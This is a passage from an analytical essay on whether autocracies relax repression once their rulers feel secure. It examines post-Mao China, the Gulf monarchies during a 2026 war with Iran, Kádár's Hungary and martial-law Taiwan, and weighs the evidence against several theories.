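In one common account, Deng and his allies granted the reform from above, and the late spread of contracting in some provinces fits this. Monthly Review, an American socialist magazine, describes how leaders in Zhejiang province resisted contracting until official meetings in August and September 1982 corrected their "leftist errors". Fewer than 40 per cent of the province's teams had given up collective farming in June 1982, but more than 90 per cent had by April 1983. Peasants can hardly have changed their minds that quickly, so many villages probably switched because their superiors told them to.

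Dali Yang's *Calamity and Reform in China* (1996) traces the early spread of household farming after Mao's death to the famine of 1959–61, which followed his forced collectivisation in the Great Leap Forward and killed about 30 million people. Yang argues that villagers and local officials in the worst-hit provinces had lost faith in large collectives, and that these provinces were generally quicker to return to household farming. Anhui, which probably lost the largest share of its people, had tried a form of household contracting in 1961 until Mao stopped it, and was among the first provinces to revive it after he died. But the provinces that starved were often poor ones with little machinery or irrigation, where large collectives had less to offer anyway, which weakens the comparison.

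Other accounts give most of the credit to farmers. The best-known story concerns Xiaogang, a village in Anhui where 18 families secretly divided the land in late 1978 and promised to bring up the children of anyone imprisoned for it. Officially, the next grain harvest was more than 3.6 times that of 1978, but the comparison is flattering because Anhui had a severe drought that year. The government later promoted the story because it suited the reform.

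These accounts are compatible if they describe different stages. Farmers and local officials who remembered the famine started the change, some leaders protected them because the harvests were good, and the central government imposed it on the remaining provinces in 1982 and 1983. If so, the party first gave up its control over farming because that control had failed to feed people and the party could not easily make them continue under it. This is closer to a concession under pressure than to a secure ruler choosing to relax control.

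### Democracy Wall

In November 1978 people in Beijing began putting up posters on a wall in the Xidan district, which became known as Democracy Wall. That year's constitution guaranteed their right to do so. According to the University of Vienna's *Justice for the Victims*, the end of the Cultural Revolution's excesses gave victims hope of rehabilitation, and many used the wall to publicise their cases. Others criticised Mao or demanded elections. So much open criticism within weeks suggests that fear had kept people quiet before.

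Deng at first told foreign visitors that the posters were normal. They helped him, since many attacked the leaders around Hua who were defending Mao's verdicts. Hu Yaobang went further in January 1979 by announcing the repeal of the "Six Principles of Public Security", under which people had gone to prison for complaining in private. But Human Rights Watch's *Whose Security?* (1997) points out that even Hu regarded serious criticism of the top leaders as a crime.

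Wei Jingsheng, an electrician at Beijing Zoo, had written a poster demanding democracy as a "fifth modernisation", in addition to the party's programme for agriculture, industry, defence and science. In March 1979 he warned that Deng was turning into a dictator. The police arrested him on 29 March. The next day Deng set out Four Cardinal Principles that nobody was allowed to question: the socialist road, the dictatorship of the proletariat, the leadership of the Communist Party, and Marxism-Leninism and Mao Zedong Thought. In October a court sentenced Wei to 15 years in prison for passing military information to a foreigner and for counter-revolutionary propaganda. The authorities closed Democracy Wall in December and removed the constitutional right to put up posters the following year.

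This sequence is hard to explain on the instrumental view. Deng tolerated critics during his contest with Hua and jailed them once he was winning it. He was stronger in March 1979 than he had been in November, because the plenum had weakened Hua. Beijing had also become more restless in the meantime, with petitioners and young people back from the countryside protesting in the streets, and a supporter of the view could argue that this explains the arrests. But Wei and his friends were a small group with no following in the army or the party.

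China's first criminal code, which the legislature passed in 1979, also limited the relaxation. Prosecutors now had to prove a counter-revolutionary purpose, an improvement on the Cultural Revolution, when courts had often ignored motives. But the code had fifteen articles on counter-revolution, including one on propaganda. Some people took Hu's speech to mean that words could no longer be a crime, but a party commission corrected them in 1981. It argued that speech was an act, and writers in several law journals explained that speaking involved "moving the lips".

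### The campaign of 1983

In August 1983 Deng launched the "strike hard" campaign against crime. The legislature widened the use of the death penalty and cut the time for appeals in serious cases from ten days to three. A commonly cited figure is 24,000 death sentences in about the first year. Most of those convicted were accused of ordinary crimes, so most of the campaign does not count as repression in the sense used here. But some offences were defined very loosely, especially "hooliganism", which could cover dancing parties and sex outside marriage.

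Courts also continued to execute people for non-violent political crimes after China's leaders abandoned Mao's campaigns against class enemies. Human Rights Watch found numerous cases from the 1980s, many involving peasants convicted of organising "reactionary sects or secret societies". The leaders were still willing to execute people in 1983, when they were as secure as at any time in the decade, with Hua out of power and harvests at record levels.

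### June 1989

Hu Yaobang lost his post as the party's general secretary in January 1987 because older leaders thought he had been too soft on student protests. When he died on 15 April 1989, students went to Tiananmen Square to mourn him. By the middle of May up to a million people were demonstrating in Beijing against corruption and for political freedom, and protests had spread to other cities. Hu's successor, Zhao Ziyang, wanted to compromise, but Deng and other elderly leaders declared martial law. On the night of 3–4 June troops shot their way into the centre of Beijing. The government admitted to about 300 deaths, including soldiers, while most outside estimates run from several hundred to a few thousand.

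The police then hunted for participants across the country. According to Human Rights Watch, some people were sentenced to up to life in prison only for defacing a portrait of Mao or tearing down government posters.

The killings are strong evidence that repression returned when the leaders felt threatened, as the instrumental view predicts. Eastern Europe's Communist governments were still in power, but Poland's was already negotiating with its opponents, and China's leadership was openly divided. But the crackdown did not restore Mao's system. Farmers kept their plots, the class labels did not come back, and Zhao spent the rest of his life under house arrest, whereas several of Mao's rivals had died in custody. As in the Soviet Union in 1957, repression rose with the threat but stayed far below its earlier level.

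### Victims in power

Many of the people who ended the persecution had suffered from it. Mao had removed Deng from office twice, and Deng's eldest son lost the use of his legs in 1968, when persecution by Red Guards, Mao's young militants, led to his fall from a window. Leaders with such memories had reason to stop secret investigations of officials, whether or not they felt secure in power.

The leaders' own experience of persecution does not explain everything they did. Wei Jingsheng got little sympathy from men who had been political prisoners themselves. Yang Shangkun, whom the plenum cleared in 1978, had spent years in prison, yet as China's president in 1989 he helped to organise the army's assault on Beijing. These men seem to have concluded that the party must stop treating its own members, but not its opponents, as enemies.

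### Whether the party felt secure in 1978

Mao's career is hard to reconcile with the instrumental view. Nobody had a realistic chance of removing him between 1949 and his death, yet he started the Anti-Rightist Campaign, the Great Leap Forward and the Cultural Revolution. Defenders of that view can reply that he did not feel secure. The 1978 communiqué gives this some support, since it explains the Cultural Revolution mainly by his wish to stop China from following the Soviet Union into "revisionism", and after Khrushchev's speech he may well have feared a successor who would denounce him. But this was a fear about his policies and reputation after his death, and if that counts as insecurity, hardly any ruler has ever been secure.

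The position of Mao's successors is harder to judge. The Central Committee declared at the start of the communiqué (republished in Beijing Review, 2009) that there was "political stability and unity throughout the country". The party controlled the army, the Gang of Four was in prison, there was no organised opposition, and the United States was about to open diplomatic relations. A supporter of the instrumental view could reasonably say that the regime relaxed repression after it had become safe.

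The leaders sounded less confident among themselves. Chen Yun, who joined the top leadership at the plenum, warned the preparatory conference that peasants might rebel if they stayed so poor, and that local party secretaries might lead them into the cities to beg for food. The crowds of April 1976 had shown that even people in the capital would defy the police. Millions of officials and their families had grievances against the party. Deng was also still competing with Hua, and the rehabilitations returned Deng's natural supporters to office.

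The leaders of 1978 probably did not expect anyone to overthrow the party soon, but they believed it had lost much of its support, partly because of persecution. In terms of the threshold rule, repression on Mao's scale no longer lowered the risk of losing power and may have been raising it. A ruler in that position gains from relaxing repression whether or not he is secure, so the rehabilitations and the end of the class labels are weak evidence that security itself makes rulers milder.

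## The Gulf monarchies

Saudi Arabia, Kuwait, Bahrain, Qatar, the United Arab Emirates (UAE) and Oman are hereditary monarchies. Most of them never used mass terror, so they provide little evidence about whether a violent regime becomes milder once it is secure. They are more useful for testing whether a regime that has long been fairly safe stays mild, and how it responds when threats to its rule grow.

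The war of 2026 helps with this test because the rulers' own leniency cannot have caused the danger, which came from abroad on a known date. The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February, and Iran fired missiles and drones at Gulf states that host American forces.

### Oil money

Gulf rulers tax their citizens lightly or not at all and give them secure government jobs, housing, cheap fuel, and free schools and hospitals. In return, citizens accept having little say in government. Political scientists call this the rentier bargain, after the rentier state, which is funded mostly by income such as oil revenue rather than by taxes. The bargain lowers a ruler's risk of losing power even without repression, because people who depend on the state for their living have less to gain from overthrowing it.

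Oil also made rulers independent of rich merchants. Earlier rulers had relied on the merchants for taxes and loans, and in 1938 leading merchants in Kuwait used this leverage to demand an elected council. Kamrava, Nonneman and colleagues (2016), writing for the think tank Chatham House, found that business families now depend overwhelmingly on the state for revenue and contracts. When these families take part in policy debates, they mostly defend their own privileges, and they have supported their rulers more strongly since the Arab uprisings of 2011.

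A threat can lead rulers to spend more on co-optation as well as increase repression. In early 2011, as protests brought down the presidents of Tunisia and Egypt, the Saudi king announced about $130 billion for housing, wages and jobs. The richer Gulf monarchies promised Bahrain and Oman $10 billion each.

Oil alone does not make a regime mild. The Conversation's *Why the Gulf monarchies have survived* points out that Iraq, Libya, Algeria and Iran also export oil but have had political crises, coups or changes of regime. Saddam Hussein used Iraq's oil revenue to pay for one of the most violent police states in the region. Under the threshold rule, oil money makes repression less necessary but also easier to afford, and income from AI might have both effects.

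### Ruling families

In *All in the Family*, the political scientist Michael Herb criticises the theory of the rentier state and gives the ruling families more of the credit for the monarchies' survival. He argues that monarchies last when the ruler's relatives hold the key state offices, because anyone planning a coup from inside the government would then need the help of people who benefit from the monarchy.

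Relatives used to be the main danger to Gulf rulers. In Abu Dhabi, family feuds killed three rulers in a row between 1922 and 1928. According to the Arab Gulf States Institute in Washington's summary of Herb's explanation, this changed as the modern state expanded. Rulers gained posts to give defeated rivals as consolation prizes, and they began to see their brothers as allies. Losing a power struggle became much less dangerous. When Abu Dhabi's ruling family replaced Sheikh Shakhbut with his brother Zayed in 1966, with British support, Shakhbut went into exile and later came home.

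This resembles the peaceful equilibrium in Egorov and Sonin's model, in which leaders spare their rivals because they expect to be spared themselves. But an agreement among relatives protects only the relatives, so a ruling family whose members don't fight each other can still imprison reformers.

The arrangement may be weakening. AGSI notes that the number of posts has not kept up with the number of ambitious royals and that technocrats and loyalists increasingly hold the less important ministries.

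Another explanation, which The Conversation puts first, is that people in the Gulf accept monarchy as a legitimate form of government. That may well be true, but it is hard to check where people can go to prison for opposing the monarchy.

### Oman after 1970

Of the six states, Oman comes closest to having relaxed repression once its ruler felt secure. Sultan Said bin Taimur kept the country so isolated that in 1970 it had three modern schools and about 10 kilometres of paved road. He answered a rebellion in the southern region of Dhofar with collective punishment, and by then Marxist-led rebels controlled most of the region. On 23 July 1970 his son Qaboos overthrew him with British help.

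Qaboos continued the war, with British officers and later several thousand Iranian troops, but he also offered the rebels an amnesty. Men who surrendered could join paid militias and fight their former comrades. When the army had secured an area, government teams drilled a well and opened a clinic, a school and a shop. Qaboos declared victory in December 1975.

The instrumental view does not explain the timing of this leniency. Qaboos offered the amnesty while he was losing the war, probably because his father's harshness had been driving people to the rebels. Mao's successors later had a similar reason for relaxing repression.

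The decades after the victory fit the view better, because Qaboos was safe and stayed fairly mild. In 1994 the government arrested a few hundred people over an alleged Islamist plot, but he pardoned those convicted the following year. Protests broke out in 2011. *Understanding the Resilience of Monarchy During the Arab Spring* (2012), published by the Foreign Policy Research Institute in the United States, describes the demonstrations in Oman as small and easily contained. Police killed at least one protester in the port of Sohar, and Qaboos dismissed ministers and promised 50,000 jobs. Courts later convicted dozens of people of insulting him or of unlawful assembly, and he pardoned them in 2013.

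Oman's many holiday pardons are not evidence of political relaxation. Khaleej Times' *Sultan of Oman pardons 459 prisoners on Prophet's birthday* (2026) reports one such pardon by Sultan Haitham, who succeeded Qaboos in 2020, but the official notice describes the prisoners only as convicted in "various cases" and does not identify any as political prisoners.

### Migrant workers and stateless residents

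The rentier bargain covers only citizens. About 1.5 million of Kuwait's 4.5 million residents are citizens, according to The National's *Kuwait revokes citizenship of more than 2,000 people in latest crackdown* (2026). In Qatar and the UAE, citizens make up about a tenth of the population. Most of the other residents are migrant workers and their families.

Under the sponsorship system, or *kafala*, a migrant's right to live in the country depends on an employer. A worker who leaves a job without permission can lose that right, and the authorities can then detain and deport him. Governments have loosened some of the rules. Since 2020, for example, Qatar has allowed most workers to change jobs without their employer's consent.

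Sponsorship mainly controls labour, so most of it is not repression in the sense used here. It becomes repression when the authorities deport people for organising. After a strike at the construction company Arabtec in 2013, the UAE ordered dozens of workers to leave. Counts of political prisoners leave out deported strikers, so a state that can expel most of its inhabitants may look less repressive than it is.

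Kuwait also has about 100,000 stateless residents, known as *bidoon*. Many of their families failed to register when the state first decided who was a citizen. The government calls them illegal residents and says many are hiding another nationality. Without papers they struggle to get work, schooling and medical care, and they risk a great deal by protesting.

The war made some foreigners more vulnerable. Human Rights Watch's *UAE* (2026) reports that the authorities detained at least five Shia foreign residents between March and May. Some had lived in the country for decades. The organisation's sources said that none had seen a judge or been formally charged. The authorities had asked at least one about his religion before arresting him.

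### Bahrain

In Bahrain a Sunni family, the Al Khalifa, rules a mostly Shia population that has long complained of exclusion from power and from many government jobs. In February 2011 protesters occupied a roundabout in the capital, Manama, and demanded an elected government. According to the Foreign Policy Research Institute, Bahrain's was the only Arab monarchy threatened by a popular insurrection that year. In March, Saudi and Emirati forces arrived to support the government, which then crushed the protests.

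An inquiry that the king had commissioned counted 35 deaths by mid-April, including five members of the security forces, and nearly 3,000 arrests. More than 4,000 people lost their jobs. Because so many families depend on the state, it can punish people by taking away what the rentier bargain gave them.

Repression in Bahrain continued for years after the protests ended. The government stripped at least 990 people of citizenship between 2012 and 2019, according to a count by the Bahrain Institute for Rights and Democracy, a group based in Britain, cited in NewsGhana's *Bahrain Strips 69 of Citizenship Over Iran Sympathy After Gulf War*.

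In April 2024 Bahrain's King Hamad pardoned 1,584 people convicted in "riot" and criminal cases. TRT World's *Bahrain's king pardons hundreds in largest amnesty in years* quotes the official reason, to maintain the "cohesion and stability" of society. The decree also marked his 25 years on the throne and came just before a holiday on which Gulf rulers often pardon prisoners. The best-known leaders of the 2011 uprising stayed in prison, but rights groups told Azhari (2026, *Iran war spurs crackdown on clerics in tiny Gulf state Bahrain*) that the 2024 pardons freed hundreds of other political prisoners. Relations with Iran were improving at the time. The relaxation therefore came when the danger was low, as the instrumental view predicts, though 13 years after the uprising.

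Bahrain's easing of repression ended during the war. NewsGhana reports that the country intercepted 194 Iranian missiles and 523 drones before a ceasefire on 8 April 2026, and that police arrested dozens of people for social media posts. In March Mohamed al-Mousawi, a Shia activist who had left prison in April 2024, died in custody. Republika's *Бахреин им го одзема државјанство на десетици луѓе*, citing an Associated Press investigation, reports that witnesses saw bruises, burns and cuts on his body. The authorities said they had suspected him of spying for Iran, which his family denies, but they later charged members of the intelligence service.

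On 27 April Bahrain's government revoked the citizenship of 69 people, all Shia of Iranian descent. The interior ministry accused them of glorifying the Iranian attacks or having contacts with foreign entities. But Human Rights Watch's *Authorities Strip Citizenship from Dozens of Bahrainis* (2026) reports that 33 were children, the youngest 19 days old, and that at least 46 of the 69 became stateless.

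The largest trial ended on 16 November, when a court sentenced 64 people to life in prison and five others to 15 years. Reuters' *Scores of Bahraini Shi'ite clerics get life in prison* cites BIRD's count that 60 of the 69 were Shia clerics. Prosecutors accused the group of working with Iran's Revolutionary Guards to overthrow the government. Rights groups allege that interrogators deprived prisoners of sleep and forced confessions. According to Libnanews' *Bahrain* (2026), prosecutors reply that the detainees received medical care and could contact their families, and that their lawyers saw the evidence and questioned witnesses.

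Bahrain's rulers faced a real danger. Iran attacked the country, and Azhari reports that some Bahrainis supported the attacks. But that does not show that the 69 defendants were plotting a revolt. The pardons also offered little protection. Human Rights Watch's *Bahrain* (2026) reports that the authorities had rearrested at least nine of the men the king had released.

### The United Arab Emirates

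Repression in the UAE is harder to connect with a visible danger. The country had little protest in 2011, although 133 people signed a petition for an elected parliament with real powers. In 2013 a court tried 94 people, many of them linked to the Islamist group Islah, and convicted 69 of plotting to overthrow the government.

In December 2023 the UAE charged at least 84 people for forming an advocacy group in 2010, which the authorities called a secret terrorist organisation. Many were already in prison for the same or similar offences. Human Rights Watch's *UAE* (2025) counts 83 convictions and 67 life sentences. A court had dismissed the cases against 24 defendants, but the Supreme Court reversed the dismissals in June 2025 and gave all 24 life sentences.

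People already in prison had probably not become more dangerous since the first trial. Human Rights Watch believes that the government wanted to stop any independent civil society from re-emerging, which would make the trial preventive repression. A supporter of the instrumental view could answer that the UAE's rulers are secure because they act this way. But if the rulers believe that, feeling secure will never give them a reason to stop. The risk of bad publicity did not deter them either, since they brought the charges while hosting a United Nations climate conference, with much of the world's press in the country.

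The war still led to more arrests. On 15 March 2026 the attorney-general ordered the arrest of 25 people over online posts, as WAM's *Attorney-General orders arrest of 25 defendants of various nationalities for expedited trial* (2026) reports. Some of the posts showed fake explosions, but others were genuine videos of missile interceptions, which he argued could spread panic and reveal the country's defences. In April the security service arrested 27 men it accused of having links to Iran and planning sabotage. Semafor's *UAE arrests Iran-linked terror cell* describes them as the largest such group any Gulf state had arrested since the war began.

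### Saudi Arabia since 2017

For decades the sons of Saudi Arabia's founder divided the ministries and armed forces among themselves. Mohammed bin Salman, the son of the present king, ended that arrangement. He became crown prince in June 2017, when his father removed an older cousin, Mohammed bin Nayef, from the succession. That November the authorities detained princes, ministers and businessmen in a luxury hotel in Riyadh. They called this an anti-corruption campaign and said it had recovered more than $100 billion. The campaign also removed Prince Mutaib, who commanded the National Guard, the last large armed force outside the crown prince's control. In March 2020 the authorities arrested Mohammed bin Nayef and one of the king's brothers.

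Saudi Arabia relaxed many social rules. The religious police lost their power of arrest in 2016, cinemas reopened in 2018, and women gained the right to drive that June. Ynet's *Saudi Arabia courts the West as executions reach record levels* (2025) links these changes to the crown prince's wish to reduce the country's dependence on oil and move closer to the West. Political control tightened, however. A few weeks before the driving ban ended, police arrested several women who had campaigned against it.

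In October 2018 Saudi agents killed the journalist Jamal Khashoggi in the kingdom's consulate in Istanbul. The crown prince denies ordering the killing, but American intelligence agencies concluded that he had approved an operation to capture or kill Khashoggi. In 2022 an appeals court sentenced Salma al-Shehab, a doctoral student, to 34 years for her activity on Twitter. Judges later reduced the sentence, and she left prison in 2025.

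Executions have also risen, as the figures in Prothom Alo's *Death penalty in Saudi Arabia* (2026) and UA.News' *Saudi Arabia's execution count in 2026 reaches 211* (2026) show:

| Year | Executions |
|---|---|
| 2014 | 90 |
| 2018 | 149 |
| 2024 | 345 |
| 2025 | 356 |
| 2026, to mid-November | 211 |

These totals are a poor measure of repression in the sense used here. Of the 356 people the state executed in 2025, 243 had been convicted in drug cases, according to the AFP count in Anews' *Saudi Arabia sets executions record in 2025, putting 356 people to death* (2026). That leaves 113, not many more than the 90 people executed for all crimes in 2014. Saudi Arabia resumed executions for drug offences in late 2022 after a pause, and this explains much of the record. Saudi authorities argue that the death penalty is necessary for public order and that they use it only after every appeal has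 failed.

A smaller number of executions were clearly political. Human Rights Watch's *Saudi Arabia* (2026) describes the cases of Turki al-Jasser, a journalist who exposed corruption in the royal family, and of two Shia men accused of offences linked to protests when they were 15 and 17. In November 2026 the state executed two men who had taken part in peaceful protests in 2011, which the authorities had long since crushed. Fadhel al-Safwani had helped organise the protests, and Jawad Qureiris had joined one as a minor.

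The war did not raise the number of executions. At the pace up to mid-November, the total for 2026 would be about 240, a third fewer than in 2025. This is weak evidence about the effect of the threat, because most cases involved drugs, and prisoners often spend years on death row. ALQST, a Saudi rights group, believes the government has used the war to intensify repression, especially of Shia. Neil Quilliam of Chatham House cautioned that a direct link is difficult to prove, UA.News reports.

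The crown prince had no obvious rival left after 2020, so the instrumental view predicts that repression should then have eased. A supporter of that view could reply that the crown prince made enemies by arresting his relatives, and so gave himself more to lose. This is plausible and fits Egorov and Sonin's model, but it also implies that a ruler who removes his rivals may not feel safe afterwards. Alternatively, repression may have continued because it had few consequences for him. Joey Shea of Human Rights Watch told reporters that the crown prince had faced no consequences abroad for the executions, and that the kingdom's sporting and entertainment events had gone ahead.

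### Kuwait

Kuwait gave its citizens more political power than the other monarchies did. Its elected parliament could question ministers and reject laws, although emirs had suspended it in 1976 and 1986. On 10 May 2024 Emir Mishal, who had taken the throne five months earlier, dissolved parliament and suspended parts of the constitution for up to four years. He faced no uprising or war at the time, but governments and parliaments had been deadlocked for years, and he said he would not allow anyone to exploit democracy to destroy the state.

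The government had begun reviewing citizenship two months earlier. It withdrew the citizenship of almost 50,000 people in 2025, The National reports, and of another 2,192 in June 2026. The National's *Kuwait revokes citizenship of 415 people in latest crackdown* (2026) reports that a further group lost theirs in October, including a billionaire, Mahmoud Haidar. *Kuwait revokes citizenship of 2,193 in new decrees* (Basir, 2026) puts the total at more than 71,000 by April 2026, not counting relatives who lost their nationality as a result, but names no source. If the figure is right, the government has withdrawn citizenship from nearly one person for every 20 who still have it.

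Officials say that "no one" is exempt from the review. The state can legally withdraw citizenship for fraud, for unauthorised dual nationality and for harming the country's "supreme interests". Much of the campaign had little to do with political opposition, because it also cancelled the citizenship that foreign women had gained by marrying Kuwaitis since 1987. The government may partly have wanted fewer people to share the oil money. But the campaign has also targeted a former member of parliament and the prominent preacher Tariq Al Suwaidan, and the order against Al Suwaidan gave no legal reason. Even if few of the withdrawals were political, Kuwaitis can see from them how much a critic could lose, and the country no longer has a parliament that could object.

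### Threat or personal power

The war supports the claim that rulers repress more when threatened. Bahrain and the UAE made new arrests within weeks of Iran's first attacks, and Bahrain reversed a relaxation that was only two years old. But threats do not explain why Saudi Arabia tightened political control after 2017 or why Kuwait closed its parliament in 2024. In both countries, the ruler was removing people or institutions that could have restrained him.

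Oman shows that one-man rule need not be harsh. Qaboos acted as his own prime minister, defence minister and foreign minister and shared little power with his relatives, yet he became milder than his father. He had inherited a system in which relatives had little power to lose, whereas Mohammed bin Salman had to take ministries and armed forces from other princes. Repression may therefore come less from one man holding all the power than from his taking it from others.

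If so, repression in Saudi Arabia should have fallen once Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman had defeated the other princes. The authorities released some political prisoners in early 2025, but they executed al-Jasser that June. By then Mohammed bin Salman had been crown prince for eight years, which seems long enough for his victory to have reduced repression.

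## Which conditions the cases share

Seven conditions come up repeatedly in explanations of why the four regimes became milder. The table shows which of them held when each relaxation began and whether the relaxation lasted.

| Case | Regime secure? | Ruler secure? | New leader? | Repression costly? | Willing labour or skills needed? | Elites afraid of one another? | Foreign opinion important? | Relaxation lasted? |
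|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet Union from 1953 | Yes | Not until 1957 | Yes | Yes | Partly | Yes | Little | Yes |
| Spain from 1940 | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | From 1959 | Little | Some | Mostly, until 1968 |
| China from 1976 | Probably | Not until about 1980 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Little | Partly |
| Gulf monarchies | Usually, but not Oman in 1970 | Usually, but not Oman in 1970 | In Oman | Little | Not from citizens | In the past, and in Saudi Arabia since 2017 | Little | In Oman, not in Bahrain |

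Most Gulf states never had mass terror to relax, so the last row draws mainly on Oman after 1970 and Bahrain in 2024.

The first entry for China is marked only "probably" secure because some of its leaders privately feared a peasant revolt. The Soviet regime was clearly secure, but it was about as secure in 1952 as in 1953, so security alone cannot explain why repression fell when it did.

The cost column is also weak evidence, because every police state is expensive. A sudden rise in cost would be better evidence, and only Spain clearly had one, when Franco's courts filled the prisons far beyond their capacity. Soviet officials had complained about the cost of the camps for years before anyone acted.

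Rulers can use force for simple work, such as felling trees, because a guard can see whether a prisoner is doing it. Force works less well for farming, engineering or other work that depends on initiative. China's need for willing labour was the most obvious, since harvests grew quickly once families could keep what they produced. However, a government can give farmers that freedom without releasing political prisoners. The Soviet entry is marked "partly" because the leaders complained about forced labour but went on using it. Gulf rulers depend heavily on foreign workers, but they can deport the ones who cause trouble.

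Spain is the exception in the column on elites because Franco dismissed ministers without killing them, so his colleagues had no urgent need for a pact to protect their lives. Whether a relaxation lasted depends on the earlier period used for comparison. China after June 1989 was more repressive than it had been a year earlier, but much less so than under Mao.

### Choosing cases by their outcome

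People cite these cases because repression fell or, in much of the Gulf, was already fairly mild. Comparing them can therefore show what such regimes had in common, but not how often secure rulers relax.

Suppose there are 100 autocracies, 80 with secure rulers and 20 with insecure ones, and 10 per cent of each group relax repression over a decade. A historian who studies only the ten relaxations will find that eight happened under secure rulers, which makes security look important even though both groups relaxed repression at the same rate.

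Cases chosen in this way can still disprove the claim that a condition is necessary, because a single relaxation without it is enough. The Soviet Union, China and Oman relaxed repression without a secure ruler, and Spain did so without a new leader. Finding a condition in every case means less when almost every autocracy meets it almost all the time. Autocrats face mass uprisings in fewer than 4 per cent of their years in power, for example, so most relaxations would happen in years without one even if uprisings had no effect on repression.

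The definition of relaxation adds another bias because it covers only regimes that remained autocratic. Mikhail Gorbachev freed political prisoners and loosened censorship from 1986, and by the end of 1991 the Soviet Union had dissolved, which other autocrats certainly noticed. Historians treat his reforms as a case of collapse or democratisation. Leaving out such failures makes relaxation look safer for rulers than it is.

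### Hungary under Kádár

Hungary is a test case from outside the original set. János Kádár took power in November 1956, when Soviet troops crushed the uprising. He publicly promised "life without fear", but in December his forces fired on unarmed crowds in several towns. In Salgótarján they killed between 50 and 130 people, according to *Reprisals in Hungary, 1956*, an account from the Hungarian history magazine Rubicon. Summary courts tried 513 people over the following year and sentenced 70 to death. Many of the victims were workers and peasants, whom the party claimed to represent. An official report in 1958 classified only 6.6 per cent of the people executed or imprisoned as "class enemies".

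In Hungary, as in Spain after 1939, executions continued well after the regime had won. The armed fighting in 1956 lasted about a week, and the government had broken the strikes and workers' councils by early 1957. But in December 1957 Kádár complained to colleagues that they had still not managed to execute enough of the uprising's main leaders. The state hanged Imre Nagy, the prime minister during the uprising, in June 1958.

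Most of the trials took place between 1957 and 1959, and the last execution was in August 1961. An amnesty in March 1963 released 3,480 people, but it excluded repeat offenders and most of the armed fighters who had killed Soviet soldiers. Rubicon mentions a man sentenced to ten years as late as 1966 for his part in the uprising. The amnesty also protected members of the elite, since it covered officials who had abused their power in the Stalinist years, according to Arcanum, a Hungarian digital archive.

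This sequence is close to what the instrumental view predicts. Kádár killed people while he was in danger and released most of the surviving prisoners once he was safe. He stayed in office throughout, so a new leader cannot explain the change. But he had also killed a rival, and in Egorov and Sonin's model a leader who has done so has little to gain from mercy. Soviet protection may be why the model does not fit him, since no Hungarian rival could have put him on trial without Moscow's consent.

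The amnesty's timing also has a diplomatic explanation. According to Hi-storylessons' *János Kádár Proclaims General Amnesty*, the United Nations took the Hungarian question off its agenda in return for the releases, which ended the country's diplomatic isolation. The deal gave Kádár a reason to free prisoners in 1963, and he could accept it because he no longer had much to fear from them. He was also trying to win people over with a slowly rising standard of living.

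### Taiwan before and after 1987

The Kuomintang (KMT), the Chinese nationalist party that lost the civil war to Mao, ruled Taiwan under martial law from 1949 to 1987. The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Transitional Justice in Taiwan* (2019) describes how the party imprisoned, tortured and executed thousands of people during this period. An official database had identified 21,257 victims when ICTJ, an organisation that works on the legacies of past abuses, reported on it. Chiang Kai-shek, who led the party until he died in 1975, intervened in 80 per cent of the cases where a harsher punishment replaced a military court's first ruling.

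The killing declined long before martial law ended. The Diplomat (2016) reports that the state executed or imprisoned most of the victims before 1960, when its main targets were members and sympathisers of the Chinese Communist Party. In Davenport's terms, the state was tamed but not pacified, because executions became less common in the 1960s while the government still suppressed civil liberties and closely monitored society.

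Taiwan had become much safer by then. The American navy began to protect the island in 1950, and the United States signed a defence treaty with it in 1954. The fall in executions came some years later under the same ruler, much as repression in Spain eased several years after the agreement on American bases. But executions may also have fallen because the earlier ones had achieved their purpose and the police had fewer Communists left to find.

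The second relaxation came when the KMT's position was weakening. The United States ended diplomatic relations with Taiwan in 1979, and the number of social protests rose from 175 in 1983 to 1,172 in 1988. Chiang's son and eventual successor, Chiang Ching-kuo, let opposition politicians found a party in September 1986, although martial law prohibited it, and he lifted martial law in July 1987. Free elections followed during the next decade. Taiwan was democratising from then on, so its later history provides little evidence of how secure autocrats behave.

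### Parties that expect to win

Chiang Ching-kuo may have allowed democratic reform because his party was still strong. *The Strength to Concede* (Slater and Wong 2013) argues from Taiwan, South Korea and Indonesia that some ruling parties introduce democracy because they expect to win free elections. Unlike officers, who give up power when they hand over to an elected government, a party can hold an election and stay in office, as the KMT did until 2000.

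In an earlier statement of the argument, Slater and Wong (2012) describe three things that have to come together:

1. The party is much stronger than its opponents, usually because it has run a capable state during decades of economic growth.
2. It gets a clear warning that its best years are over. This can be a poor election result, an economic crisis, protests against its right to rule, or a threat from a foreign patron to withdraw support.
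3. Its top leader decides that reform is the better way to keep power.

Slater and Wong call the period after a ruling party's peak, but before its serious decline, the "bittersweet spot". A party at its peak sees no reason to risk free elections. One that waits too long can expect to lose them, and its leaders may face punishment afterwards. In their 2022 book, *From Development to Democracy*, they describe two kinds of confidence that leaders need, as Hanelt (2023) explains in a review. Leaders with "victory confidence" expect to do well in elections, and leaders with "stability confidence" expect the country to stay orderly.

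The threshold rule helps show how this differs from the instrumental view. A confident party thinks its chance of losing power without repression, p0, is low today. The warning leads it to expect that its chance of losing power with repression, p1, will rise if it waits. Security makes the concession safe enough, but the party makes it only because it expects to become less secure. However, Slater and Wong are explaining free elections, which are much riskier than releasing prisoners, so a party might release prisoners without any warning.

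The main objection is that the theory is hard to test. In *Whither China?*, O'Brien (2024) finds it unclear whether it would count against the theory if China democratized or if it refused to, and asks "when is strong strong enough?" A Cambridge University Press review of *From Development to Democracy* (2023) finds that the definitions of strength and weakness seem to shift. In the book, Singapore's ruling party is too strong to need to concede, while China's was too weak to concede in 1989 and is now strong enough but has not received the warnings. If too much strength and too little can both explain a refusal to concede, the theory fits almost any refusal.

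In another review, Croissant (2023) asks how anyone can know that Singapore's leaders lack stability confidence. Only six of the twelve countries in the book tried democracy, and Thailand and Myanmar later abandoned it.

American pressure is another explanation. Slater and Wong reject the idea that Taiwan became a democracy just to keep the United States from abandoning it, but they also count a patron's threat among their own warnings, so the disagreement is about how much the pressure mattered. South Korea's rulers also faced growing pressure for democratic reforms in the 1980s, but Hanelt points out that they could have cracked down on the protests, as they had before.

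It seems unusual for rulers to make concessions out of confidence. In *Democracy by mistake*, Treisman (2020) examined all democratisations since 1800 and found that theories in which democracy was a deliberate choice may help explain up to about a third of them. In more than two-thirds, the evidence suggests that rulers were trying to prevent democracy and made mistakes. If rulers misjudge their position that often, their sense of security may be a poor guide to their actual security.

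### China under Xi Jinping

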